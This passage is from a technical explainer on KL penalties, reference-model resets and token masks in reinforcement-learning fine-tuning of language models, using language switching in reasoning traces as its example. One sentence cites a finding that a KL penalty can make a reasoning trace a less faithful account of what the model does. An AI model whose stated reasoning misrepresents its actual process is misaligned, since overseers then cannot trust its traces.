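With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, the KL penalty for this change is 0.006, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. The change therefore increases the training objective if it raises the success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.62.

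### How the cost adds up over a trace

A response's divergence from the reference model is the sum of its per-token divergences. A 10,000-token trace that averages 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 100 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.1 at R1-Zero's $\beta$. At 0.1 nats per token, the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer.

This total matters if the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward. For the same drift per token, a response that is twice as long is then penalized twice as much, so the penalty also discourages long reasoning. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers of reasoning models often put the penalty in the loss for this reason. GRPO's loss averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of a response, so the update at each token depends on their relative sizes. With $k_3$ in the loss and R1-Zero's $\beta$, the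 penalty's pull on an overused token is at most 0.001, while the push from an advantage of +1.73 is about 1,700 times as large. The pull can have an effect only because it always has the same direction, while rewards for a word that does not affect the answer cancel out on average.

### What to log

The average KL per token can hide very different kinds of drift. Sixteen positions like the one in the opening example add 99 nats to a 10,000-token trace, about as much as 0.01 nats at every position. The sixteen positions could be stray fragments of another language, while the even spread could be a slight change of style. An auditor can tell them apart by logging more than the average:

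- KL by position. If the policy has mainly learned when to stop, as the Qwen model did on grade-school problems, the divergence is high near the end of responses. A complete change of language produces a spike at the first foreign word and little after it. Only long responses reach late positions, so it is best to compare responses of similar length.
- The tokens with the highest log-ratios, with some text around each. The token in the opening example has a log-ratio of 13.1 whenever the policy samples it. Sorting the list by script shows at once whether foreign words account for the drift.
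- KL against the original model as well as the current reference model, if the developer replaces the reference model during training.

These logs require only the policy's own rollouts. Measuring KL(reference ‖ policy) over whole responses also requires samples from the reference model, but it can show that the policy has stopped writing something the reference model still writes.

### Choosing β

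In the simplest case from the previous section, training can change only how often the model switches languages. If switching raises the success rate by $g$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a switch by $e^{g/\beta}$. To keep the odds from more than doubling, $\beta$ must be at least $g/\ln 2$. For a gain of one percentage point, this minimum is 0.014, or 14 times R1-Zero's value. For a gain of ten points, it is 0.14, or 140 times R1-Zero's value. A developer who wants the KL penalty alone to prevent switching therefore needs a large coefficient, which may also slow learning.

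Huang and colleagues tested how much the penalty slows learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with several values of $\beta$, using the checkpoint as the reference model. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately, although training reward had been rising steadily. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A value of 1 prevented the fall, but accuracy stopped improving. The tests cover one model and measure only accuracy, so they do not show which value would have kept the wording stable.

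Huang and colleagues also measured both directions of the KL divergence after 100 steps. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced KL(policy ‖ reference), but KL(reference ‖ policy) fell much more slowly, which suggests that the policy had dropped some of the reference model's ways of solving problems. They attribute this to the penalty's direction, since KL(policy ‖ reference) barely penalizes such omissions. However, their main runs used $k_3$ in the loss, which reduces KL(reference ‖ policy) at each token. A more important cause may be that the trainer computes the penalty only on the policy's own rollouts. Once the policy rarely begins a certain kind of solution, few rollouts contain its later steps, so the penalty does little to preserve them.

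To remedy this, they add one correct response from the reference model to every group. They also replace the policy's probability in the clipped ratio with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so a token that is likely under the reference model can gain more probability in one update. With both changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept improving where it had declined under DAPO. The added response must be correct, because training against wrong ones pushed the policy away from the reference model and made it less stable.

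This method could also help preserve the language of the reasoning, because every group contains a rewarded example in the prompt's language as long as the reference model writes in that language. If the reference model already mixes languages, some of the added responses will too.

Although a KL penalty on reasoning can keep the wording familiar, a preliminary result from the UK AI Security Institute (June 2026) suggests that the penalty can also make the trace a less faithful account of what the model does.

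### Replacing the reference model

During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. ProRL, a long NVIDIA training run that started from a small model distilled from R1, also kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. Resetting helps because a useful policy keeps moving away from its starting point, and a penalty tied to that point grows until it blocks further improvement. When Huang and colleagues penalized distance from the original base model instead of their best checkpoint, performance deteriorated rapidly.

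Each replacement accepts all the drift so far. The penalty then charges nothing for it and resists any return to the original wording. Suppose the policy reaches the optimum before every replacement. After $n$ periods, starting from the original model $\pi_0$, it is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left(\frac{nR(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum for a single period with a coefficient of $\beta/n$. A run of 10,000 steps with a replacement every 400 has 25 periods, so a $\beta$ of 0.001 would act like 0.00004. Real policies don't reach the optimum within 400 steps, so the actual weakening is probably smaller.

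The next table applies this to the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.1. In that example, 2% of the reference model's responses switch languages, switching raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and training can change only how often the model switches.

| Periods | Responses that switch | KL from latest reference model | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
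| 2 | 13.1% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 29.1% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 52.7% | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 75.2% | 0.11 | 2.39 |

A developer who logs only the divergence from the latest reference model would see at most 0.12 nats while the share of responses that switch languages rose to three-quarters. The original model is therefore worth keeping to measure divergence, even when training no longer uses it.

Language switching that has no effect on success does not spread in this way, because the optimum preserves the reference model's proportions. But if noise has raised its share from 2% to 10%, replacing the reference model with the current checkpoint makes 10% the new baseline. A developer can first test the checkpoint for language switching and invalid reasoning on a fixed set of prompts. Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy alone may carry faults that accuracy does not measure into the new reference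 model.

### Training without the penalty

DAPO and several other variants of GRPO omit the KL penalty. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a strict penalty can keep a model that writes long reasoning too close to the reference model to develop new behavior. Mistral says it omitted the penalty from Magistral because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway, and keeping a second model in memory to measure the distance was not worth the computation.

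To measure what a model loses without the penalty, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.04$), without one, and with their own method, CARE-RFT. They tested factual accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted how often the model responded to unanswerable questions by stating that it could not answer. To measure calibration, they sampled ten answers per question and took the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives their results for GRPO.

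| Training | MATH, four attempts | TruthfulQA | Unanswerable questions declined | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| CARE-RFT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |

The standard penalty preserved most of the model's reliability on factual questions but halved the gain in mathematics. Results were similar with DAPO and GSPO, another GRPO variant, and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

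When Li and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, mathematics accuracy fell from the untrained model's 41% to 29% without the penalty and to 40% with it. This supports the argument in the section on token updates that negative advantages can damage sound steps in failed rollouts, and it shows that a reference model can limit the damage. Training only on correct answers without the penalty also reduced the TruthfulQA score, from 48.9% to 37.9%. Li and colleagues think this happened because training reinforced flawed steps in traces that happened to end correctly, but they did not check the traces for such steps.

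### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

A KL penalty that treats all token positions alike may hold the policy back where it most needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that adds two numbers in written steps. They trained it on numbers of up to $N$ digits, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for the right sum.

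Success depended on a few "critical tokens" in the steps that handle the extra digits. At these positions the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Whenever it did so, the final answer was wrong. The model was also less certain there than at other positions, which gave the researchers a way to find critical tokens automatically. They multiplied the penalty at each position by

$$w(s) = \left(\frac{H_{\max} - H(s)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

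where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, and $\kappa$ is an exponent that the developer chooses. The weight is 1 where the reference model is certain and 0 where all tokens are equally likely.

A model that could already add numbers of up to seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better with this weighting than with the standard penalty. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value. The advantage held for a wide range of exponents. But the weighting does not help where the reference model is confident and wrong, because the penalty stays at full strength there.

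A large vocabulary makes the exponent more important. With Qwen3.5's 248,320 tokens, $H_{\max}$ is 12.4. When $\kappa$ is 1, a position with ten equally likely words has a weight of 0.81, and the earlier position where one English word has 90% probability has a weight of 0.96, so the penalty is nearly uniform. When $\kappa$ is 10, the weights fall to 0.13 and 0.63. The policy could then explore more freely where the reference model gives several words similar probabilities, while a Chinese word would still receive most of the penalty where English is nearly certain. Vassoyan and colleagues tested only addition on a small model and left larger language models to future work.

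### Whether the standard penalty is unbounded

CARE-RFT also relaxes the penalty, most strongly for tokens that the policy uses more than the reference model does. Li and colleagues argue that the standard penalty grows without limit on tokens that the reference model considers very unlikely, and so overwhelms the reward and forbids exploration. They replace the reference model in the formula with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

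$$D_\alpha = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(a) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.8. The policy's probability for a token is at most $1/\alpha = 1.25$ times the mixture's, so the penalty for using a token too often is bounded.

The claim about the standard penalty depends on the estimator. The paper gives the log-ratio as its estimator but does not say whether the training runs put it in the reward, put it in the loss, or used another estimator. A plain log-ratio in the loss would have had no effect on average, which does not fit the large differences in the table. If the runs used $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO normally does, the penalty's pull on an overused token was bounded by $\beta$.

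The next table compares the coefficients that determine this pull. Each multiplies $\beta$ for a sampled token, leaving out constants that cancel on average. The ratio is the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference model's.

| Ratio | Exact gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference) | $k_3$ in loss | CARE-RFT, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
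| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 500,000 | 13.12 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Even the exact gradient grows slowly with the ratio, so it seldom outweighs the reward at a single token. In the opening example, with a ratio of 500,000 and a $\beta$ of 0.04, the pull is 0.52, less than a third of an advantage of 1.73. A penalty in the reward also includes the log-ratios of later tokens, so the total can be larger in a long response. The standard penalty did reduce the gain in mathematics in the experiments, but an unbounded pull on single tokens does not convincingly explain why.

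With $\alpha$ at 0.8, CARE-RFT barely pulls on an overused token, however rare the token was in the reference model. It mainly resists making the reference model's usual tokens less common, which seems to be enough to protect calibration and factual accuracy. But the pull on a foreign word that had gone from one in a million to half of all samples would be only $0.02\beta$, so CARE-RFT is a poor choice for a developer who wants the penalty to limit language switching.

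### Loss of diversity

The optimum of the regularised objective keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses, so uncommon solutions stay rare along with odd wording. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that the usual objective reduces diversity by design. They show that diversity can be lost with either direction of the KL penalty, which is another reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' explanation.

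When rewards differ, a small $\beta$ produces extreme preferences. A difference of 0.1 at a $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The same arithmetic applies to a language bonus. Suppose the reference model writes an English solution 60 times as often as an equally good Korean one, and the developer adds 0.1 to the reward for Korean. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

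$$\beta = \frac{0.1}{\ln 60} \approx 0.024$$

Below this value the optimal policy is more likely to use Korean, and above it English. A developer who uses both a language bonus and a KL penalty therefore has to set them together.

In the preprint of the same work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarded both answers equally. They trained it with a standard KL penalty, using several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, and all but one run ended up giving only one answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The objective cannot fully explain this, because its optimum would have preserved the original proportions. Some runs settled on 2 despite the original preference for 1, so chance during training must also have affected the outcome.

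Their remedy adds $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to the reward of each good response $y$, where $z$ is the good response in the batch with the highest probability under the reference model. Rare good responses then get a slightly higher reward than common ones, and at the optimum all good responses are equally likely. In many runs with this reward, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

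For reasoning traces, this removes a useful effect of the KL penalty. The formula measures only how improbable a response is, so it rewards a correct solution for an unusual connective just as it does for a new idea. In the earlier example, the optimum would contain "so" and 所以 equally often instead of in a 60-to-1 ratio. A developer who wants varied solutions in one language would have to exclude responses that switch languages from the extra reward.

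### Distance from the policy that wrote the rollouts

Trainers also limit the distance between the current policy and the rollout policy, which generated the rollouts. The two can differ even before an update, because the software that generates text computes probabilities slightly differently from the software that trains the model. These limits, which include clipping, keep each update reliable, but the policy can still move far from the original model.

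PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, although only about 0.1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% moves 19% of the total probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual clipping range. Rare tokens matter in practice, since those with a probability of at most 1% made up 7.8% of the tokens the researchers sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

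An earlier method, DPPO, therefore limits the change in probability itself. Once a token has moved too far and the next update would move it further, DPPO drops its gradient. Yao and colleagues replace this cut-off with a gradual one, called DRPO, which multiplies each token's gradient by

$$1 \mp \frac{|\pi_\theta(a) - \mu(a)|}{\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the rollout policy and $\delta$ is the permitted change. The sign is minus if the update moves the token further from the rollout policy and plus if it moves the token back. Beyond $\delta$, the weight for moving away becomes negative, so the update pulls the token back.

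DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings. Training without any limit sometimes worked well but lost accuracy in three settings, including a drop from 25% to 17% on a 4-billion-parameter model. The explanation for DRPO's success is less certain, because the paper reports a $\delta$ of 12.5. Probabilities can change by at most 1, so if that number is the $\delta$ in the formula, the weight always stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never becomes negative. DRPO also did better than a KL penalty that measured distance from the rollout policy, but this comparison doesn't test a penalty tied to the reference model.

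For rare foreign words, a limit on the absolute change in probability is looser than a limit on the ratio. If each batch could raise a token's probability by at most a factor of 1.2, going from one in a million to 50% would take 72 batches. With a limit of 15 percentage points per batch, it could take four. Actual updates are usually much smaller than these limits allow, but neither limit prevents the change over many batches.

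Some developers penalize this distance instead of clipping. According to Yao and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5, an open model from 2026, penalize the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the rollout policy. This is like a KL penalty with a new reference model for every batch. It can stabilize training, but it stops penalizing accumulated drift even sooner than R1-Zero's KL penalty, whose reference model was replaced every 400 steps.

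### Low-rank adapters

Drift also depends on which parameters are trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two narrow matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The correction can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, which may limit how far the policy moves.

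In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the KL divergence that grows with the adapter's rank. Their proof covers a single-layer network, and they offer it only as intuition for language models. They also trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The divergence was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

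Removing the KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 and saved an average of 7 to 20 minutes per run, or about 5% to 11% of the training time.

Rottman and colleagues also compared low-rank fine-tuning, at rank 16, with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. The low-rank runs stayed about ten times closer to the reference model, with or without the penalty, while the penalty reduced the divergence only modestly. Without the penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, but the low-rank run was unaffected. All runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited one method better than the other. Rottman and colleagues used only one random seed and describe their results as preliminary.

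A smaller divergence does not guarantee consistent language. By step 1,800, language switching had spread to every sampled response from Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a family its developers trained with LoRA. LoRA's low-rank updates can still make the same simple change in many contexts, and favoring another language may be such a change.

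## Restricting which tokens the model may sample

A KL penalty discourages the policy from sampling an unwanted word, while a token mask prevents it from doing so. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between restricting the vocabulary and replacing tokens with other units of action. The masks in this section restrict the vocabulary by probability, so they remove a foreign word only where it is improbable.

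### Three masks on one distribution

Suppose the next word in an English solution has the probabilities in the second column of the table. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the tokens that either method excludes as unreachable. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the most probable token's probability. After any of these cuts, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

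| Token | Full vocabulary | Top-k, $k = 5$ | Top-p, $p = 0.95$ | Min-p, $\rho = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90.9% |
| thus | 6% | 6% | 6.25% | 6.1% |
| wait | 3% | 3% | 0 | 3.0% |
| hence | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0 | 0 |
| 所以 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| a Korean fragment | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k depends only on rank, so it keeps the Chinese word even though "so" is 9,000 times as probable. At an uncertain position, where ten English words have nearly 10% each, it removes five good words, while the other two masks keep all ten.

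When the model is confident, top-p can leave only one token to sample. In examples from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), it allowed only "Trump" after "Donald" and only "is" after "My name". It also allowed only the correct capital for a prompt about the capitals of countries, so this strictness can help with factual answers.

### A limit compared with a penalty

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make any response common if the reference model gives it some probability. A mask has the same effect as setting that probability to zero for every response that contains an excluded token, so the model cannot sample such a response, however large its reward.

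Masking a token also means that training never measures the reward for continuing with it. If eight rollouts reach the position in the table, the chance that at least one continues with "wait" is 22% without the top-p mask. With the mask, it is zero for any number of rollouts. Losing such continuations may be one reason why top-p sampling lowered accuracy when Huang, Meng and colleagues combined it with DAPO.

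A mask restricts which tokens the model can sample, but it doesn't limit how much training can change the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Under the min-p mask in the table, "wait" could rise from 3% to 99% without penalty. A KL penalty would limit that rise, so a trainer may want to use both.

### NLPO, an early method

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that large vocabularies were a core cause of unstable training. Their models had vocabularies of 50,000 and 32,000 tokens, small by current standards. Their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO in three steps:

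1. The trainer keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it only once every fixed number of steps.
2. At each position, this lagged copy determines the top-p set, usually with $p = 0.9$.
3. The current policy samples only from that set.

NLPO also keeps a KL penalty against the original model. Ramamurthy and colleagues reasoned that a recent copy of the policy contains more information about the task than the original model does, so its mask should fit the task better.

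NLPO was tested on seven tasks: continuing film reviews, writing sentences from given concepts, summarizing news, describing tables, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and casual dialogue. The models were GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million). When training began with supervised fine-tuning, NLPO did better than PPO on all seven tasks by automatic measures, and on all five tasks where people rated the outputs. NLPO's mask removed the wrong tokens when the initial policy was poor.

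The film-review task shows how much the mask contributed. The reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a higher value suggests less natural writing.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO, no mask | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.588 | 32.4 |
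| NLPO, $p = 0.1$ | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

With the KL penalty, the mask made almost no difference at $p = 0.9$. Without the penalty, reward rose a lot under both methods, and the text became much less natural. The mask could not prevent this because the lagged copy drifted along with the policy.

### Using the same mask in the update

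Let $Z$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at a position. The sampler draws a token $a$ from these tokens with probability $\pi(a)/Z$. If the trainer computes the update with the unmasked $\pi(a)$, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is $Z$, although it should be 1 because the policy has not changed since sampling. If $Z = 0.95$ at every position, the ratio is 0.95 for each token and $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, for a response of 100 tokens. A method that weights whole responses by this ratio would give this response almost no weight.

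PPO clips each token's ratio separately, so a ratio of 0.95 has little effect. But a top-5 mask on ten equally likely words gives a ratio of about 0.5, which is below the usual clipping limit of 0.8. PPO then drops the gradient for any such token with a negative advantage, so it doesn't penalize mistakes at uncertain positions.

Some trainers compute both the old and the new probability without the mask. The ratio then starts at 1, but the mismatch still biases the update. Suppose that every continuation at a position has the same advantage $A$, so the update should change nothing on average. If $\mu$ is the masked distribution that produced the samples, the average change to a token's logit is

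$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q_v] = \eta A\,(\mu_v - \pi_v)$$

Under the top-p mask in the first table, this change is $+0.0375\,\eta A$ for "so" and $-0.03\,\eta A$ for "wait". A positive advantage makes the excluded words rarer and a negative advantage makes them more common, although no rollout contained them at this position. If the update uses the same mask, $\mu_v$ replaces $\pi_v$ and the change is zero. NLPO's published pseudocode has this bias because it uses unmasked probabilities in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio.

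*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a sampler that saves the set of allowed tokens at each position as a mask, which the trainer then applies to the current policy. Building a new set from the updated policy could exclude a token that the rollout already contains. The paper reports that top-p sampling with the saved mask preserves language consistency during reinforcement learning. It gives no figures, and the training also included a reward for language consistency, so how much the mask contributed is unknown.

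The same problem can return after training. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that using different sampling methods in training and testing could give high training rewards but poor test results, particularly in translation. Updates that use the mask do not directly train the excluded tokens, so those tokens keep whatever probability they had. If the mask kept 96% of the probability at each of 100 positions, a user sampling from the full vocabulary would have a 98% chance of getting at least one excluded token. An auditor should therefore sample the trained model both with and without the mask.

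### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (DVP; Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to reduce numerical error. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different logits. If each logit differs by at most $\epsilon$, the log probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, this limit is 0.002 for a token with 90% probability and nearly 0.02 for a very rare one.

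For rare tokens, the errors also tend to go in one direction. The sampler is more likely to pick a token when the generating software overestimates its probability, so the training software usually assigns the rare tokens in a rollout a lower probability than the generating software did. These errors add up over a long response and can make training collapse.

DVP therefore removes the extreme tail with a min-p rule:

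$$\mathcal{V}_S(s) = \left\{a : \pi(a \mid s) \ge \rho \max_b \pi(b \mid s)\right\}, \qquad \rho = e^{-13} \approx 0.0000023$$

This rule keeps every token whose logit is within 13 of the highest. Both programs apply it to their own probabilities and rescale what remains, and the update uses the ratio of the rescaled probabilities. If a sampled token is outside the training program's set, its ratio is zero and the rollout adds nothing to the gradient.

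Training now maximizes the reward of the masked policy, $J_{\text{mp}}$, instead of the reward of the full policy, $J$. At one position, the two distributions differ by the probability that the mask removes, $1 - Z$. Adding this up over a response of $T$ tokens gives the bound

$$|J_{\text{mp}} - J| \le R_{\max}\, T\,(1 - Z_{\min})$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward and $Z_{\min}$ the smallest share kept at any position. In the example, DVP would remove only the Korean fragment, so $1 - Z$ is one in a million. If no position lost more than this, the expected reward over 16,384 tokens could change by at most 0.016. If a single position lost 0.01%, the bound would be 1.6, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues argue that the mask keeps practically all the probability in nearly every context, and their proof also gives a tighter bound based on the average loss.

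The DVP experiments used Qwen3-14B-Base and mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Without a correction, the divergence between the two programs' probabilities grew quickly and training collapsed. Limiting extreme importance weights helped but left a persistent mismatch, while DVP kept the divergence stable. Combining DVP with masked importance sampling, which leaves out samples with extreme weights, gave the best accuracy on AIME 2025, a 26.55% improvement over the peak of uncorrected training. That figure compares two corrections with none, so it does not show how much DVP contributed by itself.

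DVP's threshold is far too low to control language. When "so" has a probability of 0.90, the cut-off is about 0.000002. The Chinese word has a probability of 0.0001, roughly 50 times the cut-off, so the policy can still sample it and training can still reinforce it. Excluding it would require $\rho$ to be above 0.00011.

Removing a Chinese word with a probability of 1% would require a $\rho$ of more than 0.011, which would also remove "hence". Li and colleagues warn that a $\rho$ of around 0.01 may exclude valid reasoning tokens. A mask based on script can separate a foreign word from an equally unlikely English word, which probability alone cannot do. Li, Xin and colleagues applied such masks to a finished model at decoding time.

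### Protecting rare words with Lp-Reg

A min-p filter can also protect rare words without restricting what the policy samples. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that during GRPO training, the model gradually stopped sampling words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" at low probability. It then wrote them mainly where it was already confident, so they no longer started new lines of reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common instead. Among tokens with probabilities below 10%, the useful words were on average more probable than the irrelevant ones throughout training, which suggested that a probability threshold could separate many of them.

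Their method, low-probability regularization (Lp-Reg), drops tokens below 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest into a proxy distribution. It then adds KL(proxy ‖ policy) to the loss, but only where the sampled token meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger of two models).
- It passes the filter.
- It belongs to a rollout with a negative advantage.

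In the example the cut-off is 1.8%, so "wait" can qualify for protection and 所以 cannot.

Qwen3-14B-Base trained with Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks when all rollouts came from the current policy. It averaged 57.51% with the next best method and 57.43% with GRPO. These are each method's best scores during training. A 32-billion-parameter model also trained with Lp-Reg for about 3,000 steps without collapsing. When Huang and colleagues removed the noise filter, training collapsed and entropy rose sharply.

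The formula gives reason to doubt that the benefit comes from protecting words like "wait". The penalty changes a token's logit in proportion to the token's probability under the proxy minus its probability under the policy. When the proxy comes from the current policy, this difference is only 0.0303 − 0.03 = 0.0003 for "wait", while a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 lowers the logit of "wait" by 0.56 per unit of step size. The penalty matters more if the trainer makes several updates on the same rollouts, because the proxy then stays fixed while the policy changes. If the policy's probability for "wait" had fallen to 1%, the difference would be 0.02.

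Lp-Reg's gain over GRPO on the 14B model was 6.0 points with repeated updates and 2.7 without them, but on the 32B model it was slightly smaller with repeated updates, at 3.3 points compared with 4.0. Lp-Reg also changes GRPO's clipping, so these comparisons do not isolate the penalty's effect.

Lp-Reg could also preserve language switching. It filters tokens by probability alone, so it would protect a Chinese connective with a probability of 2% in the same way as "wait".

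### How many tokens to keep

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) define a top-K policy as one that samples from the model's $K$ most probable tokens. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of responses, with a larger model simulating the human choices. They sampled the candidate responses with $K = 5$ so that the responses would vary enough for a choice between them to be informative. They evaluated the model with $K = 1$, which always takes the most probable token.

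Asghari and colleagues' best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method also used $K = 5$, so the comparison does not show whether the mask helped. They attribute the gain to other features, including a small positive constant added to every training signal. Their update uses unmasked probabilities, so by the calculation above, this constant should push probability away from the excluded tokens. A KL term over the full vocabulary, measured from a moving average of earlier parameters, counteracts this effect.

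In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared several values of $K$. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,323 hard programming problems and estimated its accuracy after 150 million generated tokens. In one version, they started with $K = 10$, raised it to 20 after 50 million tokens, and allowed the full vocabulary after 100 million.

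| Tokens available in training | Validation accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 18.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 21.5% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 23.4% | 1.3 |
| 10, then 20, then all | 23.3% | 2.5 |

The estimates are rough because the researchers evaluated the models rarely and interpolated between results up to 117 million tokens apart. In a single comparison on separate test problems, the model sampling from the full vocabulary scored 23.1%, while those using $K = 10$ and the widening schedule both scored 23.9%. A moderate top-K mask therefore did no visible harm and may have helped.

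This does not necessarily contradict the losses that Huang, Meng and colleagues saw with top-p sampling. At the example position, a top-5 mask removes 0.0001% of the probability, while the top-p mask removes 4%. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

To correct for the mask, Li and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the share of probability that the mask kept. This corrects the weight of the sampled tokens, but the model still never samples the excluded ones. It also shrinks the update where the mask removes a lot of probability, so part of the effect of $K$ may come from the size of the updates.

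They also tried widening the mask only at uncertain positions, keeping $K = 10$ wherever the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens was below 0.25 nats. This scored 25.6% in one run, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary schedule. The method could help control language, but the study did not measure language, and a ten-token mask still lets the model sample a foreign word ranked tenth.

### Masks from the current policy and from a frozen model

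The model that supplies the mask determines whether an excluded word can return.

| Source of the mask | A word excluded at the start | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Can return once its probability rises | A fixed limit on drift |
| Lagged copy, as in NLPO | Can return when the copy updates | A fixed limit on drift, and newly useful words until the next update |
| Frozen model | Stays out after the same text | Useful wording that the frozen model considers too improbable |

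A min-p mask with a $\rho$ of 0.001 has a cut-off of 0.0009 at the example position, so it excludes the Chinese word. But at another position, where the most probable English word has a probability of only 5%, the cut-off is 0.00005, and the mask allows a Chinese word with a probability of 0.0001. If training rewards that word there, its probability may also rise elsewhere, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. Once its probability exceeds the cut-off at the example position, a mask computed from the current policy no longer excludes it there.

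A frozen model would still exclude the word at the first position, whatever the policy had learned. At the second position it would allow the word, and training could then raise its probability from 0.01% to nearly 100%. After that word, the frozen model would probably continue in Chinese too, so its mask could allow a whole Chinese passage and exclude the English words that would end it.

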